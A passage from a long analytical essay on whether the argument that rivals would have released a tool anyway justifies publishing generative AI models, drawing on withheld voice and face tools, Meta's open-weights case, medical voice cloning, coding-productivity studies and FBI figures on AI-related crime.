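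A developer can fairly discount the harms and still claim credit for the benefits by arguing that the rival's tool would have been different. Perhaps it would have been just as useful to criminals but too expensive for schools. That can be true, but the developer then has to describe the rival and defend the comparison. The comparison can also count against the developer. If the likely rival was a hosted service with filters, it would have provided most of the benefit with less of the harm, and publishing open weights looks worse than waiting.

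### When every developer reasons this way

Suppose ten teams could build a tool, and each would rather nobody released it but sees no point in holding back if another team is about to publish. They will all hold back if they expect the others to, but they will all release if they expect a release. Each can then say that it was right about the other nine. The outcome depends only on what the teams expect, and every developer who publicly calls release inevitable strengthens the expectation of release.

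Widder and colleagues heard a similar claim from some participants, who called other projects competitors and described a race. The race would have stopped only if hobbyists, companies and governments, who did not coordinate with one another, had all wanted to stop.

However, release can still be likely when every team is reluctant, because it takes only one to make the tool public. If ten teams decide independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of releasing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Preventing release takes an agreement, or a tool so expensive to build that few teams can try.

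Companies have begun to write this reasoning into their rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous models, allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Those conditions help, but if several companies adopt such a clause, the least careful of them could lead the rest to lower their standards.

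### Five tools that their makers withheld

The claim that someone else would have released a tool anyway is a prediction, and it can be tested against tools that developers described but did not release. If the prediction is right, the public should soon have gotten something similar from another source.

| Tool | Reason for withholding it | What became of it | When the public had something comparable |
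|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen, Google's image generator, May 2022 | Misuse, and offensive or biased training data | Limited trials from November 2022; a later version joined the chatbot Bard in February 2024 | Three months later (Stable Diffusion) |
| Voicebox, Meta's speech generator, June 2023 | Misuse | Meta kept it and showed a restricted demonstration of a successor that December | Already (ElevenLabs); with open weights, three months later (XTTS) |
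| Voice Engine, OpenAI's voice cloner, March 2024 | Misuse, especially in an election year | OpenAI offers voice cloning to approved customers, with recorded consent | Already (ElevenLabs, XTTS) |
| VASA-1, Microsoft's talking faces, April 2024 | Impersonation | 40 stylised faces in Microsoft's Copilot, September 2025 | Two months later (Hallo); in real time, nine months later (Ditto) |
| VALL-E 2, Microsoft's voice cloner, June 2024 | Impersonation, and fooling voice identification | Microsoft kept it as a research project | Already (ElevenLabs, XTTS); a stronger open model four months later (F5-TTS) |

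"Comparable" here means that the public tool took the same kind of input and returned the same kind of output at a roughly similar quality. The dates are approximate because nobody outside the companies could run the withheld tools next to the public ones.

By this test the prediction mostly held. The public had something comparable within nine months in every case, and such products were already on sale when the three voice cloners were announced. The list somewhat favours the prediction because it includes only tools that their makers announced. The details also complicate the idea that nobody's decision mattered.

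Google's researchers worried that Imagen had learned from pictures collected from the web with little checking, some of them pornographic or racist. Stable Diffusion's developers accepted the same risk when they trained it on pictures from LAION, a source that Google had also used. Stanford researchers later traced abuse images through one of LAION's collections, which suggests that Google had been right to worry. DeepFloyd IF, a close copy of Imagen's published design, took eleven months to appear and came from a laboratory inside Stability AI. Several of Stable Diffusion's original researchers went on to found the company behind Flux. Other groups published image generators too, but those with open weights often came from the same small circle of people.

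Microsoft withheld its voice-cloning models but published the methods. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes a system that can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Twenty listeners rated how closely clips matched a sample of the speaker's voice. The clones scored 4.61 out of 5, and other genuine recordings of the same people scored 4.13. The paper gives the equations for the method. The training data were public audiobooks, and 10,000 hours worked about as well as 50,000 on the main test. The researchers used sixteen graphics chips of a type introduced in 2017. Microsoft called the system purely a research project and had no plans to give the public access.

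*VASA-1* (2024) turns one photograph and a sound recording into a video of that person talking, at up to 40 frames a second on a desktop computer with one high-end graphics card. Training took about ten days on modest equipment, and a version trained on a tenth of the clips still beat older methods on lip movement and head motion. Any competent group could see from this that building such a tool took modest resources. *JoyVASA* (2024), a method for animating portraits of people and animals from sound, came out seven months later and cites VASA-1. Its developers put their code online. A developer who publishes a method that takes few resources makes it more likely that someone else will release the tool.

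The terms on which the public got the technology also differed, and they were not inevitable even if the ability to animate a face was. Biometric Update reported that Microsoft had conceded that people might use VASA-1 to impersonate others. According to The Stack, Microsoft ruled out a product or even a demonstration until it could be certain how the technology would be used. Seventeen months later, Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits* offered users of the Copilot assistant an animated face to talk to. TechEdt's *Microsoft gives Copilot AI human-like faces for real-time chats* cites a post on Copilot's Discord server saying that the feature runs on VASA-1. Users choose from 40 faces that Microsoft deliberately made unrealistic, and at launch only some adults in Canada, Britain and the United States could use them. Users cannot upload a photograph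 of a colleague, whereas Hallo and Ditto, which anyone can download, animate whatever portrait the user supplies.

### OpenAI's restraint with Voice Engine

OpenAI could easily have made this argument in March 2024, when it announced Voice Engine, which copies a voice from a 15-second recording. Several startups already sold voice cloning, some of them to the general public (Fortune, 2024), but OpenAI did not use the argument.

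OpenAI had already released part of the technology. Its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model had powered ChatGPT's voice feature since September 2023, and a service for developers since that November, using the voices of actors OpenAI had hired. The company held back the ability to copy new people's voices. Its *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) set two conditions for any broad release of such technology: a check that the speaker is knowingly adding their own voice, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system refuses to copy. It also urged banks to stop using voices as passwords.

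More than a year later, only a short list of partners had access, according to BGR. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's newer speech models came with preset voices only. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced broader access that December, but still only for customers the company judged eligible. OpenAI currently tells organisations to contact its sales team first. The speaker must then record a fixed sentence of consent in a voice that matches the sample. OpenAI also lets any developer with an account create a new voice by describing it in words, which meets much of the demand for distinctive voices without the danger of copying a real person's.

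The restraint couldn't have prevented the fake Biden call, which had come two months earlier. But a button in ChatGPT, with its hundreds of millions of users, would presumably have led to more uses and misuses than a voice cloner people have to look for, even though the capability was already for sale. BGR's writer worried about ordinary users copying a friend's voice for fun. Nobody can count the impersonations that didn't happen, so the size of this effect can't be judged.

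Microsoft made the opposite choice a year later. On 25 August 2025 it published *VibeVoice* (2025), an open speech model that imitates the speakers in short voice samples and can produce 90 minutes of conversation between up to four of them. On 5 September it wrote that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code. Microsoft could have argued that its model added nothing because open voice cloners were already common, but it evidently thought the model made a difference. The removal had little effect because other people had already posted a copy.

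### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a way to replace "they would have had it anyway" with an estimate. They measure the marginal risk of deliberate misuse against closed models or older technology such as web search. For each kind of misuse, an analyst works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
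2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add harm that these defences do not stop.
5. Consider how easily people could strengthen the defences.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

They then applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. A study of phishing demonstrated personalised emails but did not examine whether they get past email services' built-in protections. One on biological weapons did not compare the information people can get from an open model with what they can find on the internet. One on disinformation showed that text had become cheaper to produce but left out the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably larger. A 2019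 discussion of voice cloning mentioned the defences of companies such as Lyrebird but barely examined whether they worked. The exception was a study by David Thiel and two colleagues on child sexual abuse material.

Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't establish on its own that open models made things worse. The finding doesn't support the claim that the marginal risk is low either, though others sometimes read it as proof of that.

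The researchers applied all six steps to two cases and reached opposite conclusions. For finding security flaws in software, they judged the marginal risk low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. That judgment, made in February 2024, assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Models have since become far better at finding flaws, so anyone who wants to rely on the analysis would need to redo it first.

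They judged the marginal risk considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery, which is also the best answer to the Photoshop comparison. People did make such pictures with Photoshop, and later with face-swapping programs. But once someone adapts an open image generator to a particular person and shares the result, people with no skill can make as many pictures as they like. A new tool that removes most of the work still adds harm, even if an older one allowed the same abuse. Hawkins and colleagues later counted almost 35,000 variants on Civitai, as one would expect from this analysis.

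Kapoor and colleagues name several gaps in the framework. It doesn't weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It also leaves out what society loses when a developer withholds a model, and it covers only known kinds of misuse.

Step four depends on evidence of misuse, and the researchers themselves list weak monitoring among the distinctive properties of open models. Releasing models until someone demonstrates marginal risk would therefore favour those whose misuse is hardest to see. The result also depends on the baseline. If each developer compares its model with the most recent open one, every release seems to add little risk, as each stage of OpenAI's GPT-2 release did, even if together they add a lot.

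### Meta's case for open weights

Joelle Pineau, one of the paper's 25 authors, led AI research at Meta at the time. Later that year, Meta made the best-known corporate argument for open weights. On 23 July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, a family of language models whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay with the release, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*.

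To argue for the benefits, he compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced commercial rivals. With open weights, an organisation can adapt a model to its own work, run it without sending private data to a supplier, and keep using it if the supplier changes its prices or rules. He proposed that any assessment of harm start with whether a model helps a wrongdoer more than a search engine would. He expected large institutions with the same models and more computing power to keep small abusers in check. He thought secrecy would fail against hostile states, since a model fits on a thumb drive and spies are good at stealing.

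This argument is much stronger than the hobbyists' version because it gives a reason for treating benefit and harm differently. If the most dangerous users will steal powerful models or build their own, while universities and small companies will not, then keeping weights secret removes much of the benefit and leaves the worst harm in place.

The argument works less well for most of the abuses in this history. A schoolboy who wants a fake nude of a classmate will use whatever is free and easy, not steal model weights from a data centre. Meta's own practice reflected that difference to some extent. It withheld Voicebox in 2023, and when it gave researchers Chameleon, a model that handles both text and images, in June 2024, it left out image generation.

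The American government gave the argument its most important outside support a week after the essay. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at the time. But it took a weaker position than Zuckerberg's, saying that the evidence was also too thin to rule out future restrictions, and it advised the government to build up its ability to monitor the risks.

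In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta said that this broke its terms, and that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. Meta's second point is the inevitability argument, and it is plausible here. Within days Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, which its terms had forbidden.

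Since then Meta has moved away from its 2024 position. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 commits it not to release a model it rates as a high or critical risk. To count as critical, a model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so if a rival's model would serve an attacker equally well, Meta's may not qualify. Meta published the first Llama 4 models that April but held back the largest. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open sourced. In April 2026 Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, as a hosted service and did not release the weights.

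Other companies kept releasing open models without Meta. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at reasoning, in January 2025, and Alibaba kept releasing its Qwen models. So someone else did release language models, and quickly. By the same reasoning, most of the benefits that Zuckerberg described would also have reached the public without Meta. His remaining argument is that it matters whether the supplier is American or Chinese, which he had stressed in 2024 and which has little to do with fraud or harassment.

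OpenAI has come closest to testing the premise before a release. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Its researchers first trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with open models already available, including DeepSeek's. They found that it might add slightly to what those models could do in biology but did not substantially advance what was possible. This is a claim about the risk added to that of existing open models, which for the next developer will include gpt-oss.

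## The claim that the benefits will be large

Developers rarely compare the benefits of a release with those of tools already available, although OpenAI made that comparison for the dangers of gpt-oss. They list the kinds of people a tool could help without estimating how many there are.

Checking such a list takes two questions. One is whether the benefit arrived. The other is whether it needed the kind of release the developer chose, because a patient's gain is no argument for giving a tool to everyone if the patient's hospital could have had it under a private agreement. Write G for general release and N for a narrower arrangement, such as access for chosen partners or a hosted service that checks its customers. The case for choosing G over N depends on

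$$(B_G - B_N) - (H_G - H_N)$$

and the first bracket contains only the benefits that the narrower arrangement would have missed. General release can itself mean a hosted service that anyone can join or open weights that anyone can download, and some benefits need the first without needing the second.

### Voices for people who have lost theirs

The most persuasive example in OpenAI's announcement of Voice Engine was Alexis Bogan, a young woman in Rhode Island who lost her fluent speech in August 2023, when surgeons removed a tumour from near her brain stem. O'Brien (2024) reports in *Meet the 21-year-old woman who lost her voice to disease* that her doctors gave the software 15 seconds of a cooking video she had made for a school project. She types into a phone app that only she can use, and it speaks in her teenage voice. A month after getting it, she was using it about 40 times a day to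 order coffee, ask where things were in shops, and talk to her father, who has hearing loss.

Mirza (2024) described the case in *AI Grand Rounds*, for the medical journal *NEJM AI*. The report covers one patient and includes no comparison with a stock synthetic voice.

ElevenLabs runs a much larger programme, which gives free licences to people with permanent speech loss. It began in 2024 as an American pilot for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, and aims to reach a million people. *Watch the 11 Voices Docuseries*, an article by Noel on the company's website, reports that the programme has helped about 7,000 people so far through 25 partner organisations. That is about 0.7 per cent of the target. The figure counts people who received a voice, and some of them may have stopped using it.

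Generative tools have clearly made it easier to create a synthetic version of a patient's own voice. Before them, a patient had to record hundreds of sentences. *Implementing a Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis System for a Patient* cites a study by Repova and colleagues of 61 people who were about to lose their larynx to cancer. Thirty-one were unsuitable, mostly because their voices were already too damaged or they could not cooperate fully. Only 18 of the rest were willing and able to finish, and each recorded between 210 and 1,400 sentences. Today a few seconds of audio can be enough. Rowe (2025), in *AI helps UK woman rediscover lost voice after 25 years*, describes how an assistive-technology firm used ElevenLabs' tools to rebuild the voice of Sarah Ezekiel, a British artist with motor neurone disease, from eight barely audible seconds of an old home video.

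The best study of patients so far is *The tongue may not move, but the voice will* (Dange, Rao and colleagues, 2026), from a cancer hospital in Bengaluru, India. The researchers recorded 34 people for about a minute or less each before surgeons removed half or more of their tongues. They cloned 26 of the voices, as the other eight recordings were too poor to use. They then tested the clones with three programs that banks and others use to recognise speakers. A clone generally matched its owner's real speech about as well as two samples of that speech matched each other, and better than it matched the other patients' speech. Patients and relatives rated the clones highest on whether the voice belonged to the patient and whether they trusted it, and lower on naturalness and how comfortable they felt hearing it.

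Nobody had validated that questionnaire, and the researchers didn't measure whether the clones helped anyone communicate after the operation. No one else has measured this in a proper trial either. *Prognostic Value of Primary Total Glossectomy in Tongue Cancer*, a review from late 2025, describes voice cloning after total removal of the tongue as largely unexplored. In KFF Health News's *Cancer Stole Her Voice. She Used AI, Curse Words, and Kids' Books*, an American cancer researcher said she was laying the groundwork for a trial, partly because insurers won't pay without one.

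*AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (Acoustical Society of America, 2026) reports a laboratory finding by British researchers that listeners understood voice clones in noise more easily than the human originals. Bogan had told O'Brien that she felt like a burden to her friends in noisy restaurants, so this could matter a good deal if clones of patients' voices are also easier to understand in noise.

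### Who can reach a patient

Very little of this needed a tool that can clone a stranger's voice. Since 2023, iPhone owners have been able to make a synthetic version of their own voice by reading phrases from the screen, and the phone does the processing itself. That suits many people with ALS, who usually have some warning that they will lose their speech, but it doesn't help someone like Bogan, who woke from surgery without her voice.

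Jeff Harris, who led work on Voice Engine at OpenAI, saw this difficulty. He told O'Brien that the next step was a check to ensure that users could copy only their own voices, but that this might be limiting "for a patient like Lexi". OpenAI would therefore need trusted relationships with medical providers, to whom it could give looser access. The safest form of general release would have excluded the patient whose story supported the case for the technology, while selected access served her.

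ElevenLabs now works in a similar way. According to *Expanding access*, patients or their therapists apply through a nonprofit organisation that covers their region and diagnosis. In October 2026 the company extended the programme to Spain. According to Europa Press' *ElevenLabs y adELA se unen para que el paciente de ELA* (2026), the patient uploads a document showing a speech disorder, the Spanish ALS association checks it, and the company grants the licence. The offer covers every ALS patient in the country whose voice is affected, including those who don't belong to the association.

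Giving access only to selected users depends on somebody knowing whom to select. Sonya Sotinsky, an architect from Arizona, lost her tongue and larynx to cancer in January 2022. Her doctors showed little interest in her voice, so she spent weeks beforehand recording herself swearing and reading children's books. In 2024 she found a company that could turn the recordings into a convincing clone of her voice. A cancer specialist told KFF Health News that most doctors and speech therapists in the field don't realise AI software can do this. If the company had sold only to hospitals, Sotinsky would probably still not have the clone. She pays 99 dollars a month for it, and her insurer refused to refund the 3,000 dollars she had spent on earlier speaking technology.

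Her case supports a hosted service that anyone can join, with a check on whose voice it is, but it doesn't support removing that check, since she had hours of her own recordings.

Many patients lack help with the tool rather than the tool itself. The American charity Bridging Voice points out in a fundraising appeal, *Giving Tuesday* (2026), that a voice clone works only if somebody sets it up, teaches the family to use it and is there when it breaks. The charity has an obvious interest in this argument, but the Spanish programme also relies on speech therapists, who will install the system during their visits once they are trained. Even with this help, the voice is slow. One Spanish patient who has lost all speech told Europa Press that he has to choose his moments in a conversation because he can't keep up.

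### Lessons, health workers and dubbing

OpenAI named four other uses for Voice Engine in 2024. Age of Learning, an education company, used it to narrate lessons for children. Dimagi, which makes software for community health workers, used it to coach them in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language spoken in Kenya. Livox gave distinctive voices to people who cannot speak, and HeyGen translated videos while keeping the speaker's voice.

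OpenAI published no figures on the results of these uses, such as how many children learned to read or how many health workers improved. The benefits are all plausible, but they can't be judged without such figures. Only HeyGen's use clearly requires copying a particular person's voice. The others need a good voice in the right language, which a developer can supply without letting customers clone voices.

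Dubbing has the most visible audience. YouTube reported in September 2025 that creators who added soundtracks in other languages got, on average, more than a quarter of their viewing time from people watching in a language other than the video's original. Human dubbers recorded some of those soundtracks, and some of those viewers would have watched with subtitles, so the figure is an upper limit on what synthetic speech contributed. YouTube makes automatic dubs on its own servers for channel owners, who can consent and have no reason to want a tool that works on other people's voices.

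### Film work and the disguise of witnesses

*Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), a documentary by David France, follows activists who smuggle gay and lesbian people out of Chechnya, where the authorities have tortured and killed people like them. If the authorities had recognised anyone on screen, that person or relatives still there could have been killed. Blurring the faces would have protected people but hidden their fear and grief, so France used the faces of volunteers, many of them activists in New York. Ryan Laney, a visual effects specialist, used machine learning to place these over the faces of nearly two dozen people in the film, matching each person's expressions. The edges of the added faces are slightly soft, and the film tells its audience about the disguises. When one man, Maxim Lapunov, decides to accuse the authorities publicly, the volunteer's face dissolves and his own appears.

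This is probably the best use of face swapping so far. Researchers at Dartmouth College, working with David France, found that complete replacements of this kind do not give viewers the eerie feeling that almost-human faces do. The BBC later disguised Hong Kong protesters in a similar way for its own documentary.

The film relied very little on publicly released tools. Laney built the process for this production, and the team kept the footage off the internet because a leak would have exposed the people in it. Enthusiasts had been swapping faces with free software since the end of 2017, and published machine learning research helped. But a skilled effects artist with a budget could do this without freely available software. Hosted access would have added to the risk of exposure, since it would have meant uploading the real faces to a company.

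General release might matter more to people who can't afford someone like Ryan Laney, such as a small human rights group with a dozen frightened witnesses. There are few signs that such groups use free face swappers, though they would have good reason not to publicise it. The closest audio equivalent is Hearing Their Voices, a project that helps survivors of sexual violence in war tell their stories safely. ElevenLabs supported it through its charitable programme, so this was again access for selected users rather than general release.

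DeepFaceLab's developers had promised savings for film studios, and on this claim open release has a better record. In early 2021 the Belgian effects artist Chris Umé astonished people with deepfake clips of Tom Cruise on TikTok. He told The Verge that he had used DeepFaceLab and ordinary editing software, and that the clips also took many hours of work and a skilled impersonator. After training on the free program, he co-founded Metaphysic, the company whose software made Tom Hanks and Robin Wright look decades younger in the film *Here* (2024).

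Studios had other ways to alter faces besides DeepFaceLab. Disney researchers published a method for swapping faces at film-like resolution in 2020, and studios had been making actors younger by more laborious means for years. Studios seldom publish what a shot cost, so outsiders can't calculate the savings. DeepFaceLab added a supply of people who had taught themselves to swap faces, and people also used the same free program to make pornographic fakes.

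### Pictures, and the people who make them for a living

Image generators produce work that people like. Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025), in *The Power of Generative Marketing*, gave seven generators and commercial freelancers the same advertising briefs, and the best synthetic pictures scored higher for creativity than the freelancers' work. In a field test with more than 173,000 banner views, an AI-generated banner drew up to 50 per cent more clicks than a professional stock photograph. That figure is the best result, and banners are an undemanding form of art, but the test measured what real customers did.

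Artists who adopt the tools also produce more. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art*, followed more than 50,000 users of an art-sharing site and over four million of their works. After artists took up text-to-image tools, their output rose by 25 per cent, and a viewer became 50 per cent more likely to mark a picture as a favourite. Their most novel pictures became more novel in subject, but their average picture became less so. The artists chose whether to adopt the tools, so it is hard to tell whether the tools caused these changes.

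A controlled experiment on originality had less encouraging results. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when 60 people sketched ideas for a chatbot's avatar. Some worked unaided, some could search for images, and others could use an image generator. Those with the generator stuck closer to the example they had been shown at the start, and their ideas were fewer, less varied and less original than those of people who worked unaided. The participants had only a short session with the tool, so practice might change the result. It still weakens developers' promise to unlock creativity, because the tool seems to help people more with finishing a picture than with thinking of one.

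Part of the gain to clients is income that illustrators have lost. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) examined a large freelancing site and estimated that advertisements for image-making jobs fell by 17 per cent after image generators appeared, relative to those for manual work that the tools could not do. Hui, Reshef and Zhou also found lower earnings on the freelancing site Upwork in occupations exposed to image generators. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members. Of the illustrators who replied, 26 per cent said that they had already lost work to generative AI, and 37 per cent said that it had reduced the value of their income. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, but the freelancing studies, which don't have that weakness, also found declines.

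Hosted access would have provided most of these benefits. Several of the generators in the advertising study, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, run only on their makers' servers. Open weights add the ability to train a variant of one's own, for instance on an illustrator's past drawings, and to keep it on one's own computer. Some professionals value that ability highly, but people have also used it to make almost 35,000 variants on Civitai that reproduce real people.

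### Language models and the work of programmers

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it hoped language models would lead to writing assistants, better conversational programs, translation and speech recognition. Nearly all of this has arrived, on a much larger scale than any other benefit discussed here. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, according to a study by OpenAI staff and the economist David Deming. They sent 18 billion messages a week, most of them unrelated to paid work. The benefit came through a hosted service three years after GPT-2, and hardly any of it through GPT-2 itself, the model whose release people argued about.

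Use on that scale is good evidence that people find the tool worthwhile, but weak evidence of how much better off they are. Researchers have run trials to measure that. In one from 2023, Noy and Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time and did better work. In another from the same period, customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15 per cent more cases an hour, with the largest gains among beginners. Both trials tested weaker models than today's on single tasks, so they show little about how current models affect a whole job.

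Programming has the best recent evidence because software development leaves records. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million contributions by 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States, which shows that programmers have adopted the tools.

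It is hard to say how much programmers gain from coding assistants. Early trials found that programmers using them finished set tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster, according to the review of earlier work in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). But a trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 found a slowdown of 19 per cent. The same paper reports a study that followed an entire company for more than two years.

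In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told his engineers to double their output within a year using AI. He measured output in pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that colleagues review before they are added to the shared code. Researchers had records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, which is 2.09 times as many.

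AI may not have caused all of that. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting with AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they found that output rose 1.46-fold. They put the true effect between the two figures. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

A public target can encourage people to game it, so the researchers checked whether engineers were splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Instead, the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, though this is a crude measure of quality because it misses flaws that nobody finds for a year. However, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to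 21 per cent. The firm paid for unlimited AI use, so He and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for the industry.

### More code, and not much more software

More pull requests are a benefit to the public only if better software comes out at the other end. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. They matched each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group had less chance of using AI privately. The gains shrink at every step from typing to publishing:

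| What the developer produced | With all three generations of AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17 times as many |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | up 180% |
| Pull requests | up about 150% |
| Projects worked on | up 50% |
| Releases of software | up 30% |

Their explanation is that human work remains at each stage and holds the rest back. They model each stage as combining what arrives from the stage before, X, with human effort, L:

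$$Y = \left(a X^{\rho} + (1-a) L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here σ measures how easily one input can stand in for the other, and a is the weight on X. Their estimates imply that σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose the two inputs carry equal weight. If AI doubles X while human effort stays the same, output rises by about 21 per cent. If AI makes X infinite, output rises by only 26 per cent. (The equal weights are invented for the example, but the ceiling exists whatever the weights, as long as σ is below one.)

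Demirer and colleagues then checked whether the extra software was reaching app stores. Releases of new apps have increased since mid-2025 in the Apple and Google stores and among extensions for the Chrome browser. Total use of new apps in the three months after release has not risen on any of these platforms, and a growing share of new apps has almost no users. The data can't show whether many of the new apps are poor or people need time to discover the good ones. Demirer and colleagues cite similar findings for books and images. New book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell, and an influx of AI images on a stock image marketplace crowded out established contributors.

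The two studies of programmers conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Pull requests come early in the development process, where both studies found large gains. GitHub's public records also leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves, which is the kind of work He and colleagues observed, and an improvement to a firm's internal system would never appear in an app store. So programmers have already benefited greatly, while the benefit to people who use software looks much smaller so far. Models have improved since both studies collected their data, and the stages that people carry out could shrink too.

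The tools in these two studies, including Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, are commercial products that send the work to models on company servers. Programmers needed a service that anyone could join. The measured gains don't suggest that programmers also needed open weights, though some firms with confidential code would say they need them.

### Uses that no developer foresaw

Counting the benefits listed on a release page undervalues the release, because the list includes only the benefits the developer foresaw. Many tools have turned out to be most useful in ways their makers never imagined. A developer who serves only chosen partners has to guess in advance who will benefit, and so can miss such uses.

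The most striking evidence for this reply comes from a man with ALS who can no longer speak intelligibly. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses 256 electrodes implanted in the part of his brain that controls speech. Software uses the signals to guess which sounds he is trying to make, and freely available language models turn the guesses into the most likely sentence, which a computer reads out in a voice modelled on his own from before the illness. He reached about 32 words a minute with 97.5 per cent of them correct, compared with about six words a minute on his head-controlled mouse. The follow-up, *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, spoke over 183,000 sentences and kept his full-time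 job.

People who publish language models don't usually list brain implants among their uses. Open weights suited this implant particularly well. The system has to score how probable many candidate sentences are, which a chatbot that returns only finished text doesn't allow. The models also run on computers on a trolley in the patient's house, so his private conversations don't have to pass through a company's servers. However, this is a single patient, who had surgery and the support of a team of neuroscientists, and the language models are one part of the achievement.

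The Bengaluru hospital is a second example. Its surgeons used IndicF5, an open model for Indian languages from the same family as the voice cloner F5-TTS. They ran it on an ordinary workstation with no connection to outside services, and no patient's recording left the building. Fifteen of their 26 patients spoke Kannada. When the team tried the standard English version on patients who spoke Indian English, it lost the accent. A San Francisco company choosing medical partners might never have considered this hospital.

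A third example comes from image generators. A few months after Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, researchers at Stanford University added a way to guide it with a sketch or a body pose. Their method, ControlNet, trains a copy of part of the model, which required access to its weights. Commercial services later offered similar controls.

The other side has an answer to each of these examples. The implant's designers belong to a consortium of universities and hospitals, and the Stanford group to a leading laboratory. Meta admitted applicants like these to LLaMA, so selected access could have served both. They would have needed generous access, though, which companies often don't give. Rebecca Johnson, who studies generative AI at the University of Sydney, complained to Information Age in 2024 that OpenAI had always limited scholars' access, which makes independent testing difficult.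 The hospital is a stronger case for open weights, because its doctors needed no one's permission and got a result within months.

Controlled access can also reveal unexpected uses. OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021 and reviewed what customers built with it. By March of that year, developers had made more than 300 applications without OpenAI having to think of them. OpenAI also learned about unexpected misuse this way. If people had been able to run GPT-3 on their own computers, they would doubtless have found more uses for it, but OpenAI would have heard about fewer of the bad ones.

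Anyone who credits a release with unforeseeable benefits also has to allow for unforeseeable harms. The anonymous programmer who posted the first popular face-swapping script did not predict the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya*, and Stability AI did not predict a market in variants made to depict particular women. Whether unforeseen benefits or harms are more likely depends on the tool. A language model can do thousands of things, so its unforeseen uses are bound to include many good ones. A program that copies one person's face or voice has far fewer uses, and people had named most of the good ones before it came out.

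## Adding up harms and benefits

Showing that misuse is rare and the benefits are large isn't enough to show that the benefits outweigh the harms. A developer would also have to compare the total of each, and for years nobody had either total. By 2026 dollar figures for both existed in the United States. The FBI had published its first figures for money lost in crimes involving AI, and a group of economists had estimated how much chatbots are worth to the people who use them. But the two figures measure such different things that subtracting one from the other would have little bearing on any particular release.

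### The FBI's first AI figures

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime from the public. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of 20.9 billion dollars, and for the first time it recorded whether a complaint mentioned AI. According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 22,364 complaints (2.2 per cent) did, with losses of 893 million dollars (4.3 per cent of the total).

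| Type of crime | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints (millions of dollars) | Share of all losses to that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 632.0 | 7.3% |
| Fake payment requests to businesses | 135 | 30.3 | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 19.5 | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | 626 | 19.0 | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | 18.8 | 1.4% |
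| Employment fraud | 691 | 12.6 | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.9 | 2.4% |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | 1.4 | 5.2% |

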